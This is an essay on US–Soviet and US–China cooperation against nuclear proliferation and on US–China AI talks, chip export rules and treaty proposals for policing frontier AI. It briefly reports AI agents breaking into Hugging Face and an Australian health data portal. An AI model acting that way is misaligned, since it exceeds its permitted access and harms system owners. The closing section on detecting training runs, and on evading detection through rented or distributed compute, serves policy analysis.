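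Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake. Soviet conduct supports this. Moscow was annoyed by India's criticism of the NPT in 1967 and 1968, when it feared that West Germany might follow India's example, but became lenient once that danger had passed. After invading Afghanistan, it was even willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants.

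Nuti's conclusion explains the exceptions better than Coe and Vaynman's theory, which better explains why most states stayed in the treaty. But a government's priorities are easy to infer from what it did, and if every case of tolerance counts as proof that something else mattered more, no evidence could disprove Nuti's explanation. The Pakistan case avoids this problem because American policy changed straight after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, an outside event with a known date. South Africa fits the explanation less clearly. Carter needed Vorster's help over Rhodesia and Namibia but pressed him anyway, then settled for assurances that required little of South Africa.

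### Few cases, and some that nobody can see

Six cases are too few to separate causes that occur together. Both times one superpower raised the use of force with the other, the target was China, so it is unclear whether the approaches failed because they involved force or because they concerned China. In the two clearest cases of cooperation, Moscow asked for a country with close Western ties to be restrained. Moscow might have refused a similar American request about a valued ally of its own. The North Korean case suggests otherwise, although Moscow offered North Korea power stations in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

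The cases are also a poor sample of all the countries that might have built a bomb. Governments that never began a programme because they expected the superpowers to stop them left no crisis for historians to study. Those that went ahead were more likely to believe they could resist pressure or that a superpower would protect them. Looking only at confrontations therefore makes superpower pressure seem weaker than it was.

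Counting treaty members has the opposite fault, because many had no serious interest in nuclear weapons. Verdier thinks some would have given up the option for much less than the NPT offered. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the regime substantially reduced proliferation depends on an estimate of what these states would have done without it. Sweden's prime minister told a foreign diplomat that his country's choice depended on West Germany's, but most governments in that position had no reason to disclose this.

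## Washington and Beijing on North Korea and Iran, 1991–2026

Since the Cold War ended, the United States and China have both had to deal with the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether China would work with Washington against a third country, as the Soviet Union sometimes did. North Korea and Iran both joined the NPT as non-nuclear states, and both came to depend heavily on trade with China.

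### From critic to member

In 1968 China denounced the NPT as American–Soviet collusion. Its position softened as it opened its economy to Western trade, and in 1984 it joined the IAEA. In August 1991, two months after France, China announced that it would join the treaty, and it acceded on 9 March 1992. At the time it was trying to end the diplomatic isolation that followed the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China could keep its weapons, but it could no longer lawfully help other countries get them.

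China had given Pakistan that kind of help in the 1980s, and had also agreed to build Iran a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. In October 1997, before a summit with President Bill Clinton, China promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. In return, Clinton made it possible for American companies to sell reactors to China. Iran finished the plant anyway, using Chinese designs.

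China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but went on to build more reactors in Pakistan without the full-scope safeguards the group required, arguing that an older contract covered the new reactors. The United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the same rule in 2008. Each power thus made an exception for a partner, as Moscow had when it sold reactors to India in 1988.

### Six-party talks and sanctions on North Korea

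North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Its 1994 agreement with Washington had frozen the Yongbyon reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of power reactors, but had collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. President George W. Bush did not want to bargain with North Korea alone. China had reason to fear a war on its border, since American forces were about to invade Iraq. From August 2003 China hosted the Six-Party Talks, which also included South Korea, Japan and Russia.

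In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs" in return for energy, aid and security assurances. The parties had not settled who would do what first, and in October 2006 North Korea tested a bomb. It returned to the talks, shut down the Yongbyon reactor in 2007 and blew up the cooling tower in 2008. But the six governments could not agree on how inspectors would check its declaration, and they have not held six-party talks since December 2008.

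Between 2006 and 2017 China voted for ten Security Council resolutions that imposed or tightened sanctions on North Korea. The main steps were:

- October 2006: a ban on trade in heavy weapons and nuclear and missile goods, and on selling North Korea luxuries;
- March 2016: a ban on buying its coal and iron, except for "livelihood purposes";
- November 2016: a cap on its coal exports;
- August 2017: a complete ban on buying its coal, iron, lead and seafood;
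- September 2017: a ban on buying its textiles, and a cap on sales of refined oil to it;
- December 2017: a much lower cap on refined oil, a cap of 4 million barrels a year on crude, and an order to send its workers home within two years.

China used its votes to limit the harm that sanctions did to North Korea. The livelihood exception was so loose that Chinese imports of North Korean coal rose in 2016. In September 2017 Washington proposed a full oil embargo and a freeze on the assets of the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, but dropped both to win Chinese and Russian support. The later cap on crude oil roughly matched the amount China was already thought to be sending by pipeline. Still, the 2017 sanctions sharply reduced trade for a time. China's imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018, according to Chinese customs figures.

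Beijing protected North Korea's oil supply because it feared that the country might collapse. The Quincy Institute brief on superpower nuclear cooperation attributes China's gentle treatment of the Kim government to the risk of a refugee crisis across the shared border. North Korea also keeps American influence away from China's frontier, a strategic reason that The Independent's *South Korea calls for greater Chinese efforts to bring North Korea back* mentions in connection with suspected secret Chinese aid. China fought the United States in Korea from 1950 to keep American troops from reaching that frontier. Sanctions strong enough to make Kim give up his weapons might also bring him down, and China would rather accept the weapons than take that risk.

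### China's turn to vetoes

After Kim stopped testing and met President Donald Trump in June 2018, Beijing began to call for sanctions relief. In December 2019 China and Russia proposed lifting the bans on seafood and textiles. At that stage Beijing could argue that North Korea deserved a reward for its restraint.

That argument no longer applied in May 2022. North Korea had resumed launching intercontinental missiles, and the Security Council had resolved in December 2017, with China voting in favour, to cut North Korea's oil supplies further if that happened. When the United States proposed such a cut, China and Russia vetoed it, the first time either had blocked sanctions on North Korea since the Council began imposing them in 2006. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, and China abstained.

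In November 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, asked China's president, Xi Jinping, to help restart talks with North Korea on giving up its weapons. Lee's security adviser, quoted in The Independent, said Xi promised to keep working for "peace and stability", a phrase that does not commit China to North Korean disarmament.

### Iran: from the 2015 agreement to the bombing of 2025

China was more cooperative over Iran at first. In February 2006 it voted on the IAEA's board to refer Iran to the Security Council, and by 2010 it had voted in the Council for four rounds of sanctions. It also took part in the talks that produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear agreement of July 2015. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection, and in return the other parties lifted nuclear sanctions.

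The agreement also brought the two powers close to joint action. Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons, and the United States and China co-chaired the group that was to redesign it to produce far less. American and Soviet officials never worked together in this way on a third country's nuclear plant. The redesign, however, was engineering work that Iran had agreed to rather than coercion.

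Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, while Iran was still within its limits, and threatened to punish foreign companies that bought Iranian oil. Britain took over the American role at Arak. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. That year China and Iran also deepened their ties with a 25-year cooperation plan, according to the Quincy Institute. Chinese imports of Iranian oil have since risen to more than double their pre-2020 level.

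China blames the American withdrawal for the crisis, but the withdrawal cannot fully explain the change in Chinese policy. China also turned against sanctions on North Korea, where Washington had not abandoned a comparable agreement. The withdrawal did wreck an arrangement that Beijing had helped to build, and it gave Chinese diplomats a good reason to doubt American promises.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. China condemned the attack but had no alliance with Iran and did not intervene, so Washington carried out a preventive strike without the acquiescence that Kennedy had sought from Khrushchev. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Little is known about another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025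 but has never let inspectors enter. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms (972 pounds). Iran has not told the IAEA what has happened to this stock since the bombing.

Robert Johnson warned in 1964 that an attack on China might miss important plants and drive the rest underground. In Iran, inspectors also lost access because of the bombing. Iran says they cannot return to the bombed sites until the American military threat ends.

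### The dispute over restored sanctions

The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes the 2015 agreement's procedure for restoring sanctions, called snapback. A party could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so China had accepted a rule under which its own veto could not stop the sanctions on Iran from returning.

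Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned on 27 September. China and Russia replied that the Western governments had lost the right to use it through their own violations, and that the sanctions had ended for good that October, when the Council's resolution on the agreement expired. China and Russia could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct enforcement, and they kept the committee that oversees the sanctions without a chair. When the Council voted in March 2026 on whether to discuss the subject, only China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

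In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. According to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, the vote was 23 to 3, and China, which had supported the 2006 referral, joined Russia and Niger in opposing this one. The Chinese diplomat Sun Lei called American strikes and "maximum pressure" the main causes of the crisis. On 17 September China and Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the panel meant to monitor the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that they had already rejected all eight experts the UN proposed for the panel.

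### What Trump and Xi agreed about Iran

By then the United States was at war with Iran, which it and Israel had attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, on which China depends for much of its oil. China helped persuade Iran to accept a ceasefire in April, according to American press reports. In June Washington and Tehran reached a preliminary deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The deal soon collapsed over control of the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

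Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September, soon after the Chinese veto, they agreed that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said beside Xi that both countries had an interest in seeing "that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon" and that "we both feel that very strongly" (JNS's *Trump* (2026)). In the remarks that The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) quotes from Chinese state media, Xi spoke more generally, calling on countries to adhere to the NPT.

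Xi could easily agree to this, since Iran itself says it does not want nuclear weapons. The two leaders announced no common position on how much uranium Iran may enrich, when inspectors must return or what should happen if Iran refuses. On the day they met, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran at the IAEA to readmit inspectors (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*), but China did not join them.

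Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. In their joint declaration, they promised a three-way dialogue on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but did not name Iran or North Korea (Global Times' *Full text*, 2026). A week later Trump played down reports that China and Russia were giving Iran intelligence on American forces. He said that both countries wanted the war to end and that he thought they were helping him (CBS News' *Iran War Updates*). In early December he said the United States no longer needed an agreement with Iran and would maintain its naval blockade (CBS News' *Live Updates*).

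### Petrovics's case for cooperation

In a January 2026 brief for the Quincy Institute, Ariel Petrovics argues that cooperation against new nuclear programmes still serves the United States, China and Russia. North Korea and Iran do little trade with the United States, so American sanctions work much better, and at lower cost to Washington, when China and Russia join in.

In her view, China and Russia risk having more nuclear neighbours. As the North Korean and Chinese arsenals grow, support is rising in Japan and South Korea for hosting American nuclear weapons or building their own. Russia faces similar demands in Poland and Germany. A weaker NPT would also devalue the privileges it gives the five recognised nuclear powers. She points out that the superpowers often cooperated when relations were bad, so present hostility does not rule out cooperation.

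The opposing view is that rivalry has led Russia and China to value Iran and North Korea as partners more than they fear their nuclear programmes. This fits Russia well. At the Council in September 2026, the British ambassador accused Moscow of receiving Iranian-designed drones and North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine. Petrovics herself describes how dependence on these weapons made Russia resist pressure on its suppliers. China's gains are less direct. It gets Iranian oil and a buffer in Korea, and the war in the Gulf keeps American forces busy, but that war also endangers China's energy supplies.

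Petrovics shows that China has something to lose, but not that it would gain by changing course now. A Japanese or South Korean bomb is a future possibility, while the harm to China from pressing North Korea would be immediate. Pressing Kim would also not reduce the fear that China's own build-up causes in Japan and South Korea. Her three main recommendations concern the superpowers' arsenals and hotlines rather than any third country. One was to extend the American–Russian arms treaty, which expired in February 2026.

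### Old patterns and new ones

A third country's usefulness against a rival power matters as much as it did in the Cold War. China shields Iran from American pressure, much as Washington went easy on Pakistan during the Afghan war. Washington and Beijing have stated a shared aim without agreeing on a demand, a deadline or a penalty, as Washington and Moscow did in 1977. Washington still turns to the power with more influence over the target country, as it did when it asked Moscow to bring North Korea into the NPT.

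China has far more economic influence over North Korea and Iran than the Soviet Union had over South Africa, but is reluctant to use it fully. It pressed Iran to stop fighting in April 2026, when its own energy supplies were at stake, but has not pressed as hard over inspections.

Washington restrains allies whose weapons would threaten China. In April 2023 South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay in the NPT, and the United States gave it more say in nuclear planning, much as NATO's Nuclear Planning Group had done for West Germany. Beijing benefits if South Korea stays non-nuclear, but it criticised the arrangement and gave nothing in return, whereas Moscow had signed a treaty in exchange for West German restraint.

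The two governments also lack the routine contact that American and Soviet officials maintained through the war in Afghanistan. They held talks on arms control and nonproliferation in November 2023, but China suspended further talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Even a firm agreement between Washington and Beijing might no longer be enough, because Russia can supply what China withholds. Russia has been sharing technology with North Korea, and its veto alone ended the UN panel monitoring sanctions on the country. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen would at least include Russia, but the declaration sets no date for it.

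## US–China talks on AI and third parties, 2023–2026

The United States and China had only just begun to talk about artificial intelligence when China suspended their arms control talks in July 2024. They have since agreed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons and that each should warn the other of serious AI incidents. These understandings concern the two powers' own systems. The only third-party threat they have addressed is the danger from non-state groups, which they have so far discussed without reaching an agreement.

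### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

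In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The statement included no means of checking compliance. Like the test moratorium of 1958, it was a restraint that rivals accepted for themselves, and it contained no requests to Russia, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

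### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Next Web reported that on the flight home he said he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI and the H200, an advanced chip made by Nvidia. The firmer results were on trade, but the new Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive goods", which the Council on Foreign Relations takes to exclude AI and advanced chips. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought China had a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication, but noted that Beijing also hopes to leap ahead with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

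The two governments announced a formal arrangement after Xi's visit to Washington that September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, a series of talks "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but it still calls the talks an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence.

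The White House did not say how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident would call for its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal.

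Triolo thought each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Warning the other government about an attack would be harder, because the warning might reveal how the sender had detected the attack.

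The closest Cold War parallel is the September 1971 agreement on reporting nuclear accidents, which left out the joint measures against third countries that Semenov had proposed. The AI channel likewise provides only for warnings. It excludes third countries even when they are the victims, so Australia would not be told through it about an AI agent in its own systems.

### Shenzhen and the November round

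The fact sheet promised a "next exchange" by November 2026 but did not specify whether it would be between officials or the presidents. The Korea Times interpreted it as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as inaugural, although "next" suggests that the governments counted some earlier conversation as an exchange.

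Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the American preparations. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report on the speech, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was more specific than anything in the September announcement. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

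Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Chinese state media (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

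Washington made more concrete claims the next day. Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi had put the Lima commitment in writing, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new one appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how it would work.

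Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that Trump gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

It is therefore unclear whether the November round took place. The presidents did discuss AI, which fulfilled the promise if the "next exchange" meant their meeting. But public accounts of Shenzhen do not mention a separate session where officials compared testing methods or settled how the incident channel would operate.

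The presidents' next chance was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they planned to meet for the fourth time that year. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington had stripped down the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting.

### Non-state actors and other governments

Bessent has raised third parties several times. According to Arab48, he said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about dangers including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. Yeni Şafak reports that he said future talks could also cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups. So far these are topics for discussion, and the announced results of the summits include no rule or programme to stop anyone from obtaining advanced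 models.

Washington and Beijing can agree on measures against non-state actors much more easily than on measures against another government. A criminal gang or terrorist group usually has no great power protecting it, and neither Washington nor Beijing would expect to gain an ally by helping it obtain a dangerous model. Each can also do much of the work at home by requiring its companies to protect their models from theft and check their customers. A third country's government may be a trading partner or ally of one of the two powers, and such ties made cooperation over Pakistan and North Korea difficult.

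The two aims can still overlap. In April 2004 the United States and China both voted for Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorists and smugglers. A similar rule for AI would require the governments of third countries to supervise developers and data centres, but would still let those governments build frontier AI themselves.

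Neither the published summit results nor the reported remarks of Trump, Xi and Bessent include a proposal to stop or limit another government's AI programme. Either government could still have made one privately. Kennedy's question to Khrushchev about China was secret, and historians documented it only decades later.

Bessent also sees China as part of the problem. In the CNBC interview he said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Chinese developers publish many of their strongest systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An effective agreement to keep advanced models from non-state actors would therefore have to restrain American and Chinese companies first.

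### What each government rules out

Trump does not want international rules for AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that it had "some bad elements" and needed watching. Before Xi's September visit, he said he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. His promise of joint guardrails two months later is hard to reconcile with these statements, unless he objects only to rules that other countries help write and not to a private arrangement with Xi.

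China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI, but said in the same answer that the UN should have the central role. In a UN body, developing countries would help write the rules. China presents itself as their advocate, so it would be embarrassing for it to join the United States in restricting what some of them can build. Khrushchev had a similar reason to put Harriman off in 1963, when Harriman raised China's nuclear programme.

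Both powers are recruiting third countries. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, describes two groupings. Pax Silica, led by the United States, has 26 signatories and aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has grown from 29 members to 37, most of them developing countries. The editorial compares them to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but acknowledges that Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration and that Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. The competing nuclear aid programmes of the 1950s are a better comparison.

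### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting how third countries use AI hardware, in order to keep computing power from China. American controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The department said it wanted to stop companies from getting round its controls through "data centers in third countries", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

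The rule has two main parts. The first, which applies worldwide, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other places under American arms embargoes, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers subsidiaries of those companies and access through intermediaries. It can also apply to chips a data centre already has if the owner later starts renting them to such a customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

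The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit allows roughly 750 of them. If 750 H100s ran for 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, around a tenth of the estimated number used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run services and train modest models, but not enough to train a frontier model at one site. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, which makes it harder to split a large training run between several.

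The other part names particular countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to almost any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The list includes members of both new groupings, as Singapore has signed up to Pax Silica and Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil have joined the Chinese organisation.

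The department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them. Washington can also use these licences to slow the named countries' own AI projects, although its stated reason for requiring them is diversion to China. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 other countries already needed licences, and officials will decide case by case on applications for data centres with restricted customers.

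The Nuclear Suppliers Group also set conditions on what buyers did with equipment after delivery, but Moscow helped write the group's rules and applied them to Soviet exports. The chip rule targets China, whose foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Commerce Department says it issued the rule at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury, so Bessent's department was tightening controls on China while he prepared the AI dialogue with Beijing.

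The rule also formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had required licences worldwide for chips and for the weights of some advanced models. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but it was the only American export control written to keep such weights from spreading abroad, a goal close to what Bessent wants to discuss with China.

Washington may have trouble making the new controls last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. A court could therefore find that the department has exceeded its powers. China is also building its own chips. Bessent says China is buying few H200s and is probably many years behind, but if it catches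 up, it could supply data centres in third countries itself.

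## Could the United States and China jointly police frontier AI in third states?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed jointly stopping another country from building frontier AI. In 2025, two groups of researchers published the fullest proposals for something similar, but they disagree about whom to restrain.

### Proposals for enforcement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is best known for a theory of deterrence in which rival powers sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI. It separately proposes nonproliferation measures aimed at terrorist groups and "small pariah states". Governments would track AI chips after sale, and the chips would report their location so that smuggled ones could be found. Developers would not release open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. The United States and China could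 support these measures without giving up any of their own AI development, and France or South Korea could continue theirs too.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would restrain everyone, including the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is already over the limit. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The United States and China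 would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body under it.

Countries that stayed outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Every member would also promise to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members against such work in non-member states. On the scale of cooperation, members would be promising acquiescence before they knew the target or the method, whereas Kennedy could not get Khrushchev's acquiescence even for a single named country.

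MIRI's proposed agreement covers third states because developers there could otherwise catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both powers stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably reach the same level in a couple of years. They accept that no government yet has the political will for their agreement.

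The policy proposals of 2026 are much more modest. They concern what the two powers do at home and tell each other, and do not address the policing of third states. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safeguards and shares limited information about new threats. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to exchange technical practices without negotiating commitments. The Center for American Progress asks the two governments to give methods of controlling AI time to catch up with its capabilities.

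### A shared view of the danger

The two governments' fears about AI have moved closer together since 2024. The Chinese delegation at that year's Geneva talks treated runaway AI as an academic subject, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of the model's hacking abilities, and alarm in both capitals helped revive the talks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks despite their rivalry.

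However, fearing AI in general is different from fearing a particular country's AI. The Soviet Union worked for the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it feared a West German bomb. Neither the United States nor China has shown such fear of French or Indian models, and each worries far more about the other. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits now.

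The MIRI proposal's answer is that if superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, neither Beijing nor Washington would gain anything by protecting or tolerating an ally's project. In the earlier example of powers A and B, neither would have a reason to protect the target, and both would put pressure on it. The logic is sound, but both governments would have to believe the premise, and at present both encourage their companies to build more capable systems.

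Official opinion can change quickly. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs a research centre on AI policy, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Later that week Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

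### Detecting a large training run

A frontier training run needs a great deal of equipment. Consider one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025 by outside estimates. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and in training it might manage 40 per cent of that. Together, 100,000 such chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

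or about 145 days. Each chip draws around 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so the site would need about 150 megawatts, as much as 120,000 or so American homes. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost $3 billion.

Satellite images would probably reveal such a site during construction, since it needs large halls, cooling equipment and its own electrical substation. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That is plausible at 150 megawatts, but a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. American analysts had the same trouble in 1963, when they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a reactor.

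Sales records would show who bought the chips, unless smugglers or resellers had hidden the final buyer. Washington can get these records for Nvidia's chips and Beijing for Huawei's, so each government would learn something by exchanging them. Electricity records could show the steady, heavy demand typical of a long training run. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But such records belong to the host government, which may itself be under suspicion, and a site with its own generators would not appear in the grid's figures.

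A government or company could avoid building a conspicuous site by renting chips abroad. The American rule of November 2026 caps rentals by companies from China and other embargoed places, so an Indian company's rental of 100,000 chips in Malaysia would not count towards the cap. The rule's paperwork might still expose the rental. Katten explains that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. A developer could also split the training run between sites (distributed training). Ten sites of 15 megawatts each would look like ordinary commercial data centres, although moving data between them would slow the work.

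Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for new tasks, is even harder to detect, because a developer who starts from an open-weight model avoids most of the computing used to train it. The table applies the same assumptions to four cases.

| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large run above | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 145 days | 150 MW |
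| A model of equal ability three years later | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 145 days | 5.6 MW |
| A new model at MIRI's ceiling | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.5 MW |
| Fine-tuning at MIRI's ceiling for existing models | 10²³ | 100 | 29 days | 0.15 MW |

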